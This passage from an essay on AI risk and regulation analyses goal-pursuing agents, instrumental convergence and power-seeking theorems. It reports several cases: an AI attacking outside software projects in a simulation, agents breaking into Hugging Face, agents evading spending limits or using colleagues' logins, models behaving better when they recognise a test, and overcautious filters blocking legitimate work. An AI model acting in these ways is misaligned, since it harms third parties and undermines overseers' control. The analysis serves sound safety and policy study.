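Ng was writing against a particular law. In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused more than $500 million in damage. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and models that someone had altered with further training costing more than $10 million. Their developers would have had to:

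- take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and write and follow a safety plan
- pay for a yearly outside audit of how well they followed the plan
- keep the ability to shut down every copy of the model under their control.

Of the three sources of hazard, the bill started from capability, using the cost of training as a stand-in. Ng objected that the bill could make developers liable for what other people did with their models. He argued that it was "practically impossible" for any developer to make sure that nobody would use a model to cause great harm. He repeated the argument in TIME after the bill passed the state assembly, and added that a pencil manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. He named two better examples for lawmakers to follow, a bill against sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had passed and federal guidance on fake product reviews, both of which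 deal with particular uses.

Howard offered some technical evidence for this complaint. Someone had retrained Qwen 2, a Chinese model, for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version answered questions about Taiwan and the Uyghurs quite differently. Under the terms Wiener had announced by June, the original developer would have remained responsible for a model that someone else had retrained so briefly. The $10 million threshold in the final bill didn't fully remove the problem, because such a change costs far less than that.

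The bill's defenders answered that it had never required guarantees. Brookings points out that an earlier version required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this didn't mean full certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, add that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. A motor manufacturer who takes reasonable care doesn't normally have to pay for the damage when a stranger uses the motor in a bomb, and a careful AI developer would have had a similar defence under the final bill.

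Other defenders chose different comparisons. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, compared AI with explosives, which have peaceful uses but whose makers and sellers must follow rules. He also asked who should pay for half a billion dollars of damage if the developer doesn't, since the cost would otherwise fall on everyone else. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, pointed to medicines and aircraft, whose makers can't simply vouch for their products' safety.

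Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a reason to extend the law to more models. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. This second reason, which Ng also gave, supports regulating uses instead of models.

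Newsom explicitly agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its coverage also depends on how much computing power is used to train a model.

### When the same skill is dangerous everywhere

A motor contributes very little to a guided bomb. The maker still needs explosives and a guidance system, which are much easier to monitor than motors. An AI model may contribute the part that is hard to get. A model that can turn an unknown browser flaw into a working attack can do so as a coding assistant, as a chatbot with a code interpreter, or as a program on a criminal's own computer. Regulating one of those products would leave the skill available in the others.

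No regulator sees every application. Health authorities inspect medical devices and financial authorities inspect banks, but nobody inspects what a person does at home with a model that anyone can download. Zvi makes this objection in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that restrictions on use can't be enforced against users, let alone against the systems themselves. The defences Narayanan and Kapoor prefer don't require anyone to find the criminal, since a spam filter works no matter who sent the email. But defenders need something to filter, and they may not have it when an attack uses a flaw they have never heard of.

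Both sides also start from the same fact and draw opposite conclusions. Ng acknowledges that there is no known way to stop people from retraining an openly released model to remove its safeguards. Brookings reports that removing them took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 with the leading open models of 2024. Ng thinks it would be unfair to hold developers liable for something they can't prevent. Bengio points to an open model that nobody could take back, even though people were using it against the developer's terms to generate child pornography on a massive scale. If a developer can't fix a model after release, that is a reason to examine it more carefully beforehand.

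Howard would prefer to regulate only deployment, because a released model is just a list of numbers and a text file until somebody runs it. That is true, but after release the developer can no longer prevent a harmful deployment. Waiting until deployment is reasonable for a skill whose misuse a court could deal with afterwards, such as writing fake reviews, but it is a poor choice for one that could cause hundreds of deaths the first time anyone used it.

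The evidence on how many abilities are of this second kind has changed. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, compared with the tools people already had. Since then OpenAI has reported its results with GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux operating system. Narayanan and Kapoor's method of comparing a model with existing tools is still a good one, but their 2024 result is no longer much evidence about the strongest models.

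This supports testing models for a few abilities that could do great harm in almost any setting, but it doesn't justify treating every large model as dangerous. Ng's approach remains better for harms that depend on the setting, such as a hiring program rejecting older applicants, because a test of the model alone would probably miss them.

### Licences for goods and limits on research

Governments have long controlled goods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. More than 40 countries coordinate their lists of such "dual-use goods" through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each issues its own export licences. The lists describe goods by measurable properties, such as the precision of a machine tool. An exporter checks whether a product is listed, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer intends to do with it. The authorities can then allow the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.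 In many countries, they can also require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect the buyer is building weapons of mass destruction.

Some materials face stricter controls. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Experts call uranium highly enriched above 20%, and international inspectors account for uranium more strictly the nearer it is to weapons grade. In the United States, laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks.

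Controls on materials don't cover knowledge, so governments also oversee some research. After two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the US government adopted a policy in 2012 on "dual-use research of concern". The policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as those that might make a vaccine ineffective. When a federally funded project matched both lists, officials weighed its benefits against its dangers and could ask the researchers to change the experiment or how they communicated the results.

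On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden applied the term to AI. His Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally without people labelling it
- has at least tens of billions of adjustable values
- is useful in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or would do so after an easy modification.

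The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government.

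The definition sensibly covered a model's abilities regardless of its safeguards, since people can remove those. But evading human control doesn't belong with the other two examples. Someone who buys uranium decides whether to use it for electricity or a bomb, whereas a model that escapes its operator's control isn't carrying out anyone's purpose. The order put a hazard from the model's own behaviour under the label "dual-use", which normally refers to the user's intentions.

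President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had also issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted models whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

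### Copying and general ability

That exemption for public weights shows that the comparison with controlled materials is weaker because models can be copied. If somebody steals ten kilograms of uranium, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing what is left, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. As Howard notes, there is no technical way to confine a released model to a particular group. Making another copy also costs almost nothing, whereas producing more enriched uranium requires a large industrial plant.

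A model's generality also makes its intended use harder to check. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so a licensing officer can ask a buyer to state one and judge whether it makes sense. A general-purpose model may have millions of users who each ask for many things, and a stated purpose such as "software development" excludes very little. A developer also cannot easily sell the useful capabilities and withhold the dangerous ones when defenders and attackers need the same skill. The nearest equivalent of the 20% enrichment line is a capability threshold, but a model's measured ability varies with its prompts and tools, whereas uranium's enrichment does not depend on who holds it.

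Copying matters much less while the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers can only send requests. The developer can then refuse a customer, as an exporter of machine tools can. It can also see what the customer does with the product and withdraw it, while the exporter can seldom do either.

### A medicine program with its goal reversed

A small company showed in 2022 how little it can take to turn a beneficial program to a harmful purpose. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described software they had built to suggest molecules for new medicines. It normally scored a molecule higher if it was likely to act on a disease and lower if it was likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they reversed the toxicity part of the score so that the program searched for poisons.

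In less than six hours it suggested about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. To turn one of the molecules into a weapon, someone would also have to find a way to make it and obtain the ingredients without attracting attention. The demonstration is good evidence that the program could search for poisons, but much weaker evidence about how much it would help a terrorist.

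This case is an almost perfect example of dual use. Keeping medicines safe required the program to predict toxicity, and the same ability made the reversed search possible. The program had no goal except the one its operators gave it, and it could affect the world only through people who read its output.

Ng's advice to regulate applications would have helped little. Drug regulators examine medicines before patients take them, and don't normally inspect a company's software for ideas it could produce with a different setting. The 2023 US definition wouldn't have covered the program either, because the program was specialised and had far fewer than tens of billions of adjustable values. This supports Newsom's warning about small, specialised models. It also supports Marcus's comparison with explosives, since controls on the sale of chemical ingredients would still apply whichever program had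 suggested the molecule.

### Restricted access to Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and later GPT-6 Cyber, for approved users, an arrangement that resembles a private licensing system. Like an export officer, the company considers who is asking and what they intend to do, because a defender and a thief can use the same skill.

Because OpenAI keeps the weights, it can monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this monitoring a notable advantage of closed models. They think it is much easier than building a model that can't be misused, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each separately. Their warning about refusals also seems justified, since Axios reported that Astra's filters may block legitimate work.

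The arrangement has two weaknesses that government licensing shares only in part. OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves, whereas a government department doesn't profit from the licences it grants. The restrictions also bind only OpenAI's customers, so they will protect much less if another developer releases a similar model for anyone to download. By then, though, defenders may have used the delay to repair some of the flaws.

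Restricting access is still a reasonable response to the risk that a person might tell Astra to attack somebody. The comparisons with knives, motors and controlled goods work best in cases like this, where the system follows instructions and the harmful purpose comes from a user. Police can look for that user, product makers can block the routes to harm, and developers can decide whom to trust with the most dangerous skills. But in AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside software projects that nobody had asked it to touch, and vetting customers wouldn't have prevented that.

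## What changes when a model pursues goals

When Astra attacked outside projects in AISI's simulation, it seemed to be working towards the hacking task somebody had set it. Behaviour like this is goal pursuit, which means a system keeps working towards an outcome when circumstances change, whoever set the outcome. If the bank rejects a payment, the invoice agent is pursuing a goal if it tries to pay the supplier another way, perhaps from a different account, but following a procedure if it stops. The definition doesn't require consciousness or wishes. A tester can check for goal pursuit by blocking the usual route and watching what the system does next.

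### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. People concluded from this that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

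Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that studied the record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener argued that people may not understand a learning machine's strategy until the machine has finished, when it is too late to stop it. In one example, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

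Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces an extract in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Its apparent intentions, he argues, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel accepts that a machine can have subsidiary intentions, which is most of what Wiener's argument needed. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, but it derives a plan from the order to maximise production, and the owner would have rejected that plan if he had seen it in time. Samuel's point about rules fits a program written line by line better than a trained model. The contractor in the invoice example rewarded speed, and the agent came to skip the delivery check without anyone writing a rule that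 told it to.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines lay in human "stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will. Samuel had a good case about the computers of 1981. But Wiener hadn't abandoned his earlier view as completely as Samuel implied, since a badly chosen purpose is also a human shortcoming.

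### Four assumptions behind the tool analogy

Harari gave a modern version of Wiener's warning in Davos in January 2026. A person decides whether to use a knife on salad or on somebody else, he said, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The image is memorable, but it gives an assessor little to check. It also suggests that the knife needs a murderous aim of its own, which the bottle factory didn't. It is more useful to separate four things that people normally assume about a tool:

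- Its purpose comes from the user.
- It does harm only if somebody misuses it or it malfunctions.
- It can affect only what somebody has connected it to.
- It doesn't react when people inspect or restrict it.

The user of a goal-pursuing agent supplies only part of its purpose. A manager who tells the invoice agent to clear this month's bills sets the outcome, but the agent works out the steps, each with a smaller aim. One of those aims might be to find a colleague's password, which the manager never chose and may never hear about. Training also shapes these aims, because the contractor's rewards led the agent to prefer fast routes. An investigator would therefore have to look beyond the user's intentions to explain why the agent sought the password.

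An AI system can do harm without being misused or malfunctioning. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "misuse" for cases in which people deliberately do harm with AI, and "misalignment" for cases in which a system works exactly as programmed but pursues something its makers didn't want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts some small examples from research in which the systems weren't broken. One system was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end.

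Calling every unwanted result a malfunction doesn't help find the fault. Recent surveys of experts also allow for serious harm without misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They separated attacks that need a human to use AI as a weapon from "dangerous capabilities", which might cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. That figure summarizes opinions and doesn't show how much of the danger the experts attributed to goal pursuit.

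The assumption about connections fails because a goal gives a system a reason to look for routes that nobody listed. Suppose the company removes the agent's payment tool by mistake but leaves its browser logged in to the bank. An ordinary invoice program would report an error, but the agent may find the browser session and use it. A skilled agent could even create a new route, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

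A model may behave better during an inspection because it recognises the test, whereas uranium stays just as enriched when an inspector arrives. Having a goal can make this worse, because if failing the test would lead to retraining, passing helps the model achieve that goal. An agent can also get around a restriction without intending to deceive anyone. If the company limits it to 50 euros per payment, it might settle a 400-euro bill in eight instalments, and the limit would no longer restrict how much it spends.

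A model that answers one question at a time, without memory or tools, may fit all four assumptions quite well. An assessor should therefore check them for each system, and again when the system gets longer tasks.

### From many goals to the same few steps

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that some of a goal-pursuing system's behaviour is predictable even if its goal could be almost anything, and that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected advanced systems to share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea but disliked the word "drive". He noted that people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

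The argument is easiest to examine as four premises. Bostrom's own statement runs the second and third together, and Thorstad explains why they need separate support:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
2. A few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.
3. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those aims.
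4. Some will pursue them far enough to take control away from humanity permanently.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he cautions that giving a system a particular goal may not be easy in practice. The premise matters because it removes the common reassurance that a clever enough machine would see what is right and do it. Bostrom argues that even if moral truths would move any fully rational agent, a system could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty it needs to grasp them.

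The second premise is part of what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. This reason doesn't apply to an invoice agent that cares only about today's bills, because it gains nothing from running tomorrow. An agent also has a reason to keep its present goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. But Bostrom also describes agents that would have good reason to change their own goals, for example by adopting the goal of keeping their promises so that others will trust them.

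The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) points out that Bostrom's article defends two theses openly and leaves a third implicit. The worry is that some of the "good tricks" an AI would discover while pursuing its goal are not benign.

Thorstad criticizes the third and fourth premises. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The fact that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world, so usefulness shows even less about how far an agent will go.

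Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The fourth premise requires a system that gives far too little weight to humanity's loss of control, and he finds no example of a badly learned goal that comes close. Most of the famous examples involve very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand instructions much better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined an AI that gives everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do with that aim, the model rejected the idea and gave sensible moral reasons.

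The bank robbery is a good objection, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because the capability to explain why an act would be wrong doesn't show a disposition to refrain from it. Mythos 5 often agreed that its attack would do harm and then carried on. That case still falls far short of the fourth premise. For most assessors, though, the third premise is the important one, because a company can lose a great deal of money to an agent that collects a few unnecessary passwords, whether or not any AI ever threatens humanity.

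### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give the second premise a mathematical basis. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that yields the most reward possible.

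They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. A state where the agent can either remain or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

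Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep options open. In an invented example, an agent can accept shutdown or go through a door to any of three other permanent states, and it cares only about where it ends up. If all four rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, shutdown is best one time in four. The result doesn't depend on the draws being random. Whenever shutdown is the single best outcome, swapping its reward with that of any of the other three states makes it best to go through the door. There are three such swaps, so for every arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown, there are three that favour staying on.

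"Most" here means most of the rewards one could write down, but developers choose particular ones. If the only reward is for being shut down, the optimal agent shuts down, and shutdown then has the most power by Turner and colleagues' measure. The result also depends on how much an agent values later rewards. With γ at 0, it considers only the next reward, so the extra states beyond the door give it no reason to go that way.

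The theorems also assume optimal behaviour, and real models are not optimal. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory to systems that learn, and they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and covers a wide range of ways to make decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the system from one outcome to another. The result still describes what happens across many possible settings and doesn't predict which setting training will produce. The power involved can also be very modest. A system can keep a range of options open without disempowering anyone, and Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't establish the strongest version of the thesis that he sets out.

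### The same disposition at two levels of skill

A goal-pursuing system can have a dangerous disposition long before anybody sees it, because the system isn't yet good enough at the dangerous option to choose it. Suppose an agent values completing its task at 1. A permitted route succeeds with probability 0.60. An unauthorised route, such as using a colleague's login, carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 0.5, or an average penalty of 0.10. The agent takes whichever route is worth more on average, so it takes the unauthorised one only when that route's probability of success exceeds 0.70.

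| | Permitted route | Unauthorised route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled system | 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | Unauthorised |
| Less skilled system | 0.60 | 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52 | Permitted |

Both systems weigh success and penalties in the same way. The less skilled one would pass every test of this kind, and its developer might conclude that it respects permissions. If the developer then trained it to be better at hacking and changed nothing else, it would start to break in once its chance of succeeding by the unauthorised route rose above 0.70. A tester could reveal the disposition earlier by making the unauthorised route easier, for instance by leaving a password in an open file.

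By the same sums, the company could deter the more skilled system by raising the penalty above 1.0, raising the chance of catching the agent above 40%, or improving the permitted route until it succeeded more than 70% of the time. If the system also learned to hide its tracks, so that the chance of a penalty fell to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 4. If the permitted route were impossible, even the less skilled system would take the unauthorised one, since 0.52 is better than zero. Testers therefore need to check that their tasks can be solved. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested that theirs could not.

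Thorstad's objection about the bank fits into the example too. Suppose training had given the agent a scruple, meaning a penalty it assigns to acting without permission whether or not it is caught. In the example, a penalty a little above 0.10 would keep the more skilled system on the permitted route, and one above 0.30 would do so even if the unauthorised route always succeeded. The dispute between Thorstad and his opponents is largely about whether training will produce strong enough scruples. Nobody has shown that language models make decisions by adding up numbers like these, so the example illustrates how skill and disposition interact but can't be used to forecast how often a system would act without permission.

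### Could capable systems do without goals?

One possible remedy for the trouble caused by goal pursuit is to build systems that don't pursue goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers on AI risk for neglecting this possibility. He distinguished an agent from a "tool AI" that would work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it with some alternatives but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could handle any question this way, leaving each decision to a person.

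Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers Karnofsky was criticising, replied that displaying a plan doesn't make it safe. A driver can easily see whether a route goes through a lake, but people can't judge a thousand-step plan for a new medicine so easily. A program that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find one whose drawbacks nobody notices. Oracles have the same problem. Karnofsky's proposal still has an advantage over an agent, because a person can stop between steps.

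In his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern Branwen raised a different objection: people have strong incentives to turn tools into agents. A trading program that waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Agents may also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect or which calculation to run next will learn faster than one that can't. If Gwern is right, a company that builds only tools will be safer, but competitors that build agents may put it out of business.

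In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to a single superhuman agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do anything such an agent could, including developing better services, without any one of them pursuing a broad, long-term goal. It is less clear who would coordinate the services. People would slow everything down, while an AI coordinator would start to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

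Bengio, Cohen and colleagues made the most detailed recent proposal, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It combines a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities. If a company asked such a system about a proposed payment, it might estimate a 30% chance that the goods never arrived. The company's software could then block any payment for which that chance exceeded a set limit.

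Bengio and colleagues want people to use the system for research, for building more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do. They also try to prevent it from developing goals. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast influences voters, and a system might learn to make its forecasts come true. They therefore suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers affect nothing. They also set the training objective so that it doesn't depend on real-world events. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because the objective has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it.

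This research plan is supported by argument, not by a working system. The guardrail's reliability depends on how accurate its probabilities are in situations unlike its training data, where an agent is most likely to do something new. The proposal also allows for Gwern's point, since nobody would need a guardrail for agents if companies were going to stop building them. For developers who build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues list simpler precautions, such as narrowing a system's knowledge, limiting its actions and keeping its planning short. These correspond roughly to reducing its capability, its access and its goal pursuit.

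Since then the industry has mostly built agents. The growing share of action tools in Stein's download data fits Gwern's prediction, although the data don't establish the cause. Thousands of servers each offer a few narrow functions, somewhat like Drexler's services, but a general-purpose agent usually decides which to call. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, but nobody appears to have published a complete version on the scale of the leading models. The closest thing in wide use is the monitoring that developers apply to their own agents, which fills the guardrail role but usually relies on ordinary language models, without the safeguards against hidden goals that Bengio and colleagues propose.

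### The case against machine goals

Many scientists think the whole discussion rests on treating machines as people. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as examples. Pinker has argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people confuse the two because evolution gave humans both intelligence and a taste for dominance. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in 2019 that animals have an instinct to survive because their ancestors needed it, whereas AI systems did not evolve and engineers have no reason to add the instinct.

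These are good arguments against films in which a computer becomes conscious and hates its makers. They are less effective against Bostrom, who opens his article by warning against imagining machines as human. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over the second premise, which doesn't depend on a machine having instincts. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has to keep running to complete the task.

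LeCun answered that competent engineers would build safeguards into the objective. That is a reasonable expectation, and it moves the dispute from whether the problem exists to how well the safeguards work. The evidence so far supports both sides a little, since an explicit prohibition stopped most, but not all, of Astra's attacks in AISI's selected scenarios.

Another sceptical paper, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), reads Omohundro as claiming that for goal-seeking systems the goal always justifies every means, and finds the claim misguided. In the worked example, such a system would be an agent with no scruples. It is fair to ask for evidence that real systems are like that, but an agent with weak scruples may also take the unauthorised route when the chance of success is high enough.

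A further objection, in Samuel's spirit, is that today's models have no goals of their own and only follow the ones people assign. This may well be true of most of them. But an assigned goal is enough for every step from the second premise onwards, because a stolen password is just as useful for pursuing it, and the harm to the password's owner is the same. The goal's origin does matter for fixing the problem. If the goal came from the task, the company can rewrite its instructions, but a goal that came from training may persist however often the instructions change.

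### Animals and employees

People who give up the tool analogy usually compare AI to something that acts for itself. The two most common comparisons can be tested against the same four assumptions.

| | Animal | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its purpose | Instinct and training | The employer's instructions and the employee's own aims |
| Harm without misuse or malfunction | Yes, a healthy dog may bite | Yes, for example by cutting corners to meet a target |
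| Reach beyond what it was given | Limited, for example by escaping | Wide, through skill and other people |
| Reaction to inspection and limits | Resists a leash but rarely recognises a test | May behave well only while the manager is watching |
| Where the comparison with AI fails | Animals can't read instructions or write software | Employees fear dismissal and can't be copied |

The law on animals already takes their dispositions into account. Under a long-standing rule in English and American law, a keeper who knows that a tame animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was not careless. Keepers of wild animals such as tigers are liable whatever they knew. Many American states have since made dog owners liable even for a first bite.

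If the rule applied to AI, propensity tests would become legally important. A company that deployed a model after reading that it had attacked outsiders in tests could hardly claim ignorance of the danger. Companies might therefore prefer not to test, so lawmakers would have to require the tests or hold companies responsible for what they should have found out. It would also be hard to decide what behaviour is unusual for a model of its kind. People know roughly how a spaniel behaves, but one sentence in a model's instructions can change its behaviour, and a new model may replace it within months.

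In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggested another animal comparison after the attack on Hugging Face. They use "feral" for something once tame that escaped control and became worse than wild, like the goats that people brought to islands, where the animals destroyed the vegetation. They warn that a hurried attempt to regain control can make matters worse, and recommend small measures that people can monitor and reverse.

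That is sensible advice for a society facing an unfamiliar technology, but the word "feral" is much less useful for diagnosing a particular system. Ravetz and colleagues give the printing press and the telegraph as historical examples. Neither pursued a goal; millions of people found uses for them that their inventors had not intended. Calling a model feral therefore doesn't tell us whether it sought out a new route itself or people spread it too widely, and those problems need different fixes.

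The comparison with employees fits goal pursuit better. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. They usually escape liability if the employee was acting purely for private reasons, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who hits someone while speeding to finish a round is still doing the job, but one who has driven across town to see a friend may not be. An agent that breaks into another firm's computer to complete its assigned task resembles the speeding driver, so on this comparison the company that set the task would pay, and nobody would have to prove that the agent had a will.

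Courts can't simply apply the rule, because an AI system is not a legal person and nobody employs it. Someone harmed by an AI system normally has to show that a company was careless or sold a defective product. Harari asked the leaders in Davos whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, which could own property and go to court. Recognition might leave the injured person worse off, if the company could then argue that the AI system should pay from its own account.

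Harari also told the story of Vortigern, a king in fifth-century Britain who is said to have invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, only for them to stay and take the country. The mercenaries had ambitions before he hired them, and the invoice agent may have none. But ordinary employees have reasons to behave that a model lacks, such as a salary, a reputation and the fear of prison. A penalty influences a model only to the extent that training has made it do so. Unlike employees, copies of a model also share the same habits, so if one is dishonest, the others probably are too.

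Companies have never relied entirely on knowing their employees' characters. Many require a second signature on large payments, and the rule would work for the invoice agent too, as long as the second signer isn't another copy of the same model.

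## Combining the three and choosing what to restrict

A second signature can stop a bad payment whatever the agent's habits are, but it takes up a manager's time. To decide which payments need one, the company has to estimate how often bad payments would otherwise get through, which depends on the agent's skill, habits and reach together.

The political scientist J. David Singer combined two such factors in 1958, when he proposed that the threat one government perceives in another equals the other's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. Multiplying makes sense because the threat disappears if either factor is zero. British nuclear weapons don't alarm Washington, and neither does a hostile state with no weapons. The formula describes how alarmed a government is likely to be, which may differ from how much danger it is in.

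The three factors resemble the means, motive and opportunity that detectives look for in a suspect. Capability is the means and reach is the opportunity. Disposition corresponds to motive, although a model that skips a check out of habit may have no motive at all. The analogy is also limited because a detective investigates a single past crime, while an assessor has to estimate how many harmful events are still to come.

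### Counting harmful events

For a given period of use, the estimate is:

expected harmful events = runs × chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that the needed actuator is within reach

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a year. In 0.1% of tasks, an agent tries to pay a bill with a colleague's bank login. The agent can reach the bank account in 10% of those attempts, and 5% of the attempts that can reach it succeed. The company should expect 0.5 harmful events a year, or one every two years. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

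The company then switches to a stronger model that succeeds 50% of the time, ten times as often as the old one. That change alone would raise the expected number of harmful events to 5 a year. The stronger model also finds logins that the old one would have missed, which raises reach to 40%, so the company should expect 20 harmful events a year, 40 times as many as before.

| Invented case | Attempts | Attempts that can reach the account | Harmful events |
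|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Stronger model, if only success changes | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Stronger model, if reach changes too | 100 | 40 | 20 |
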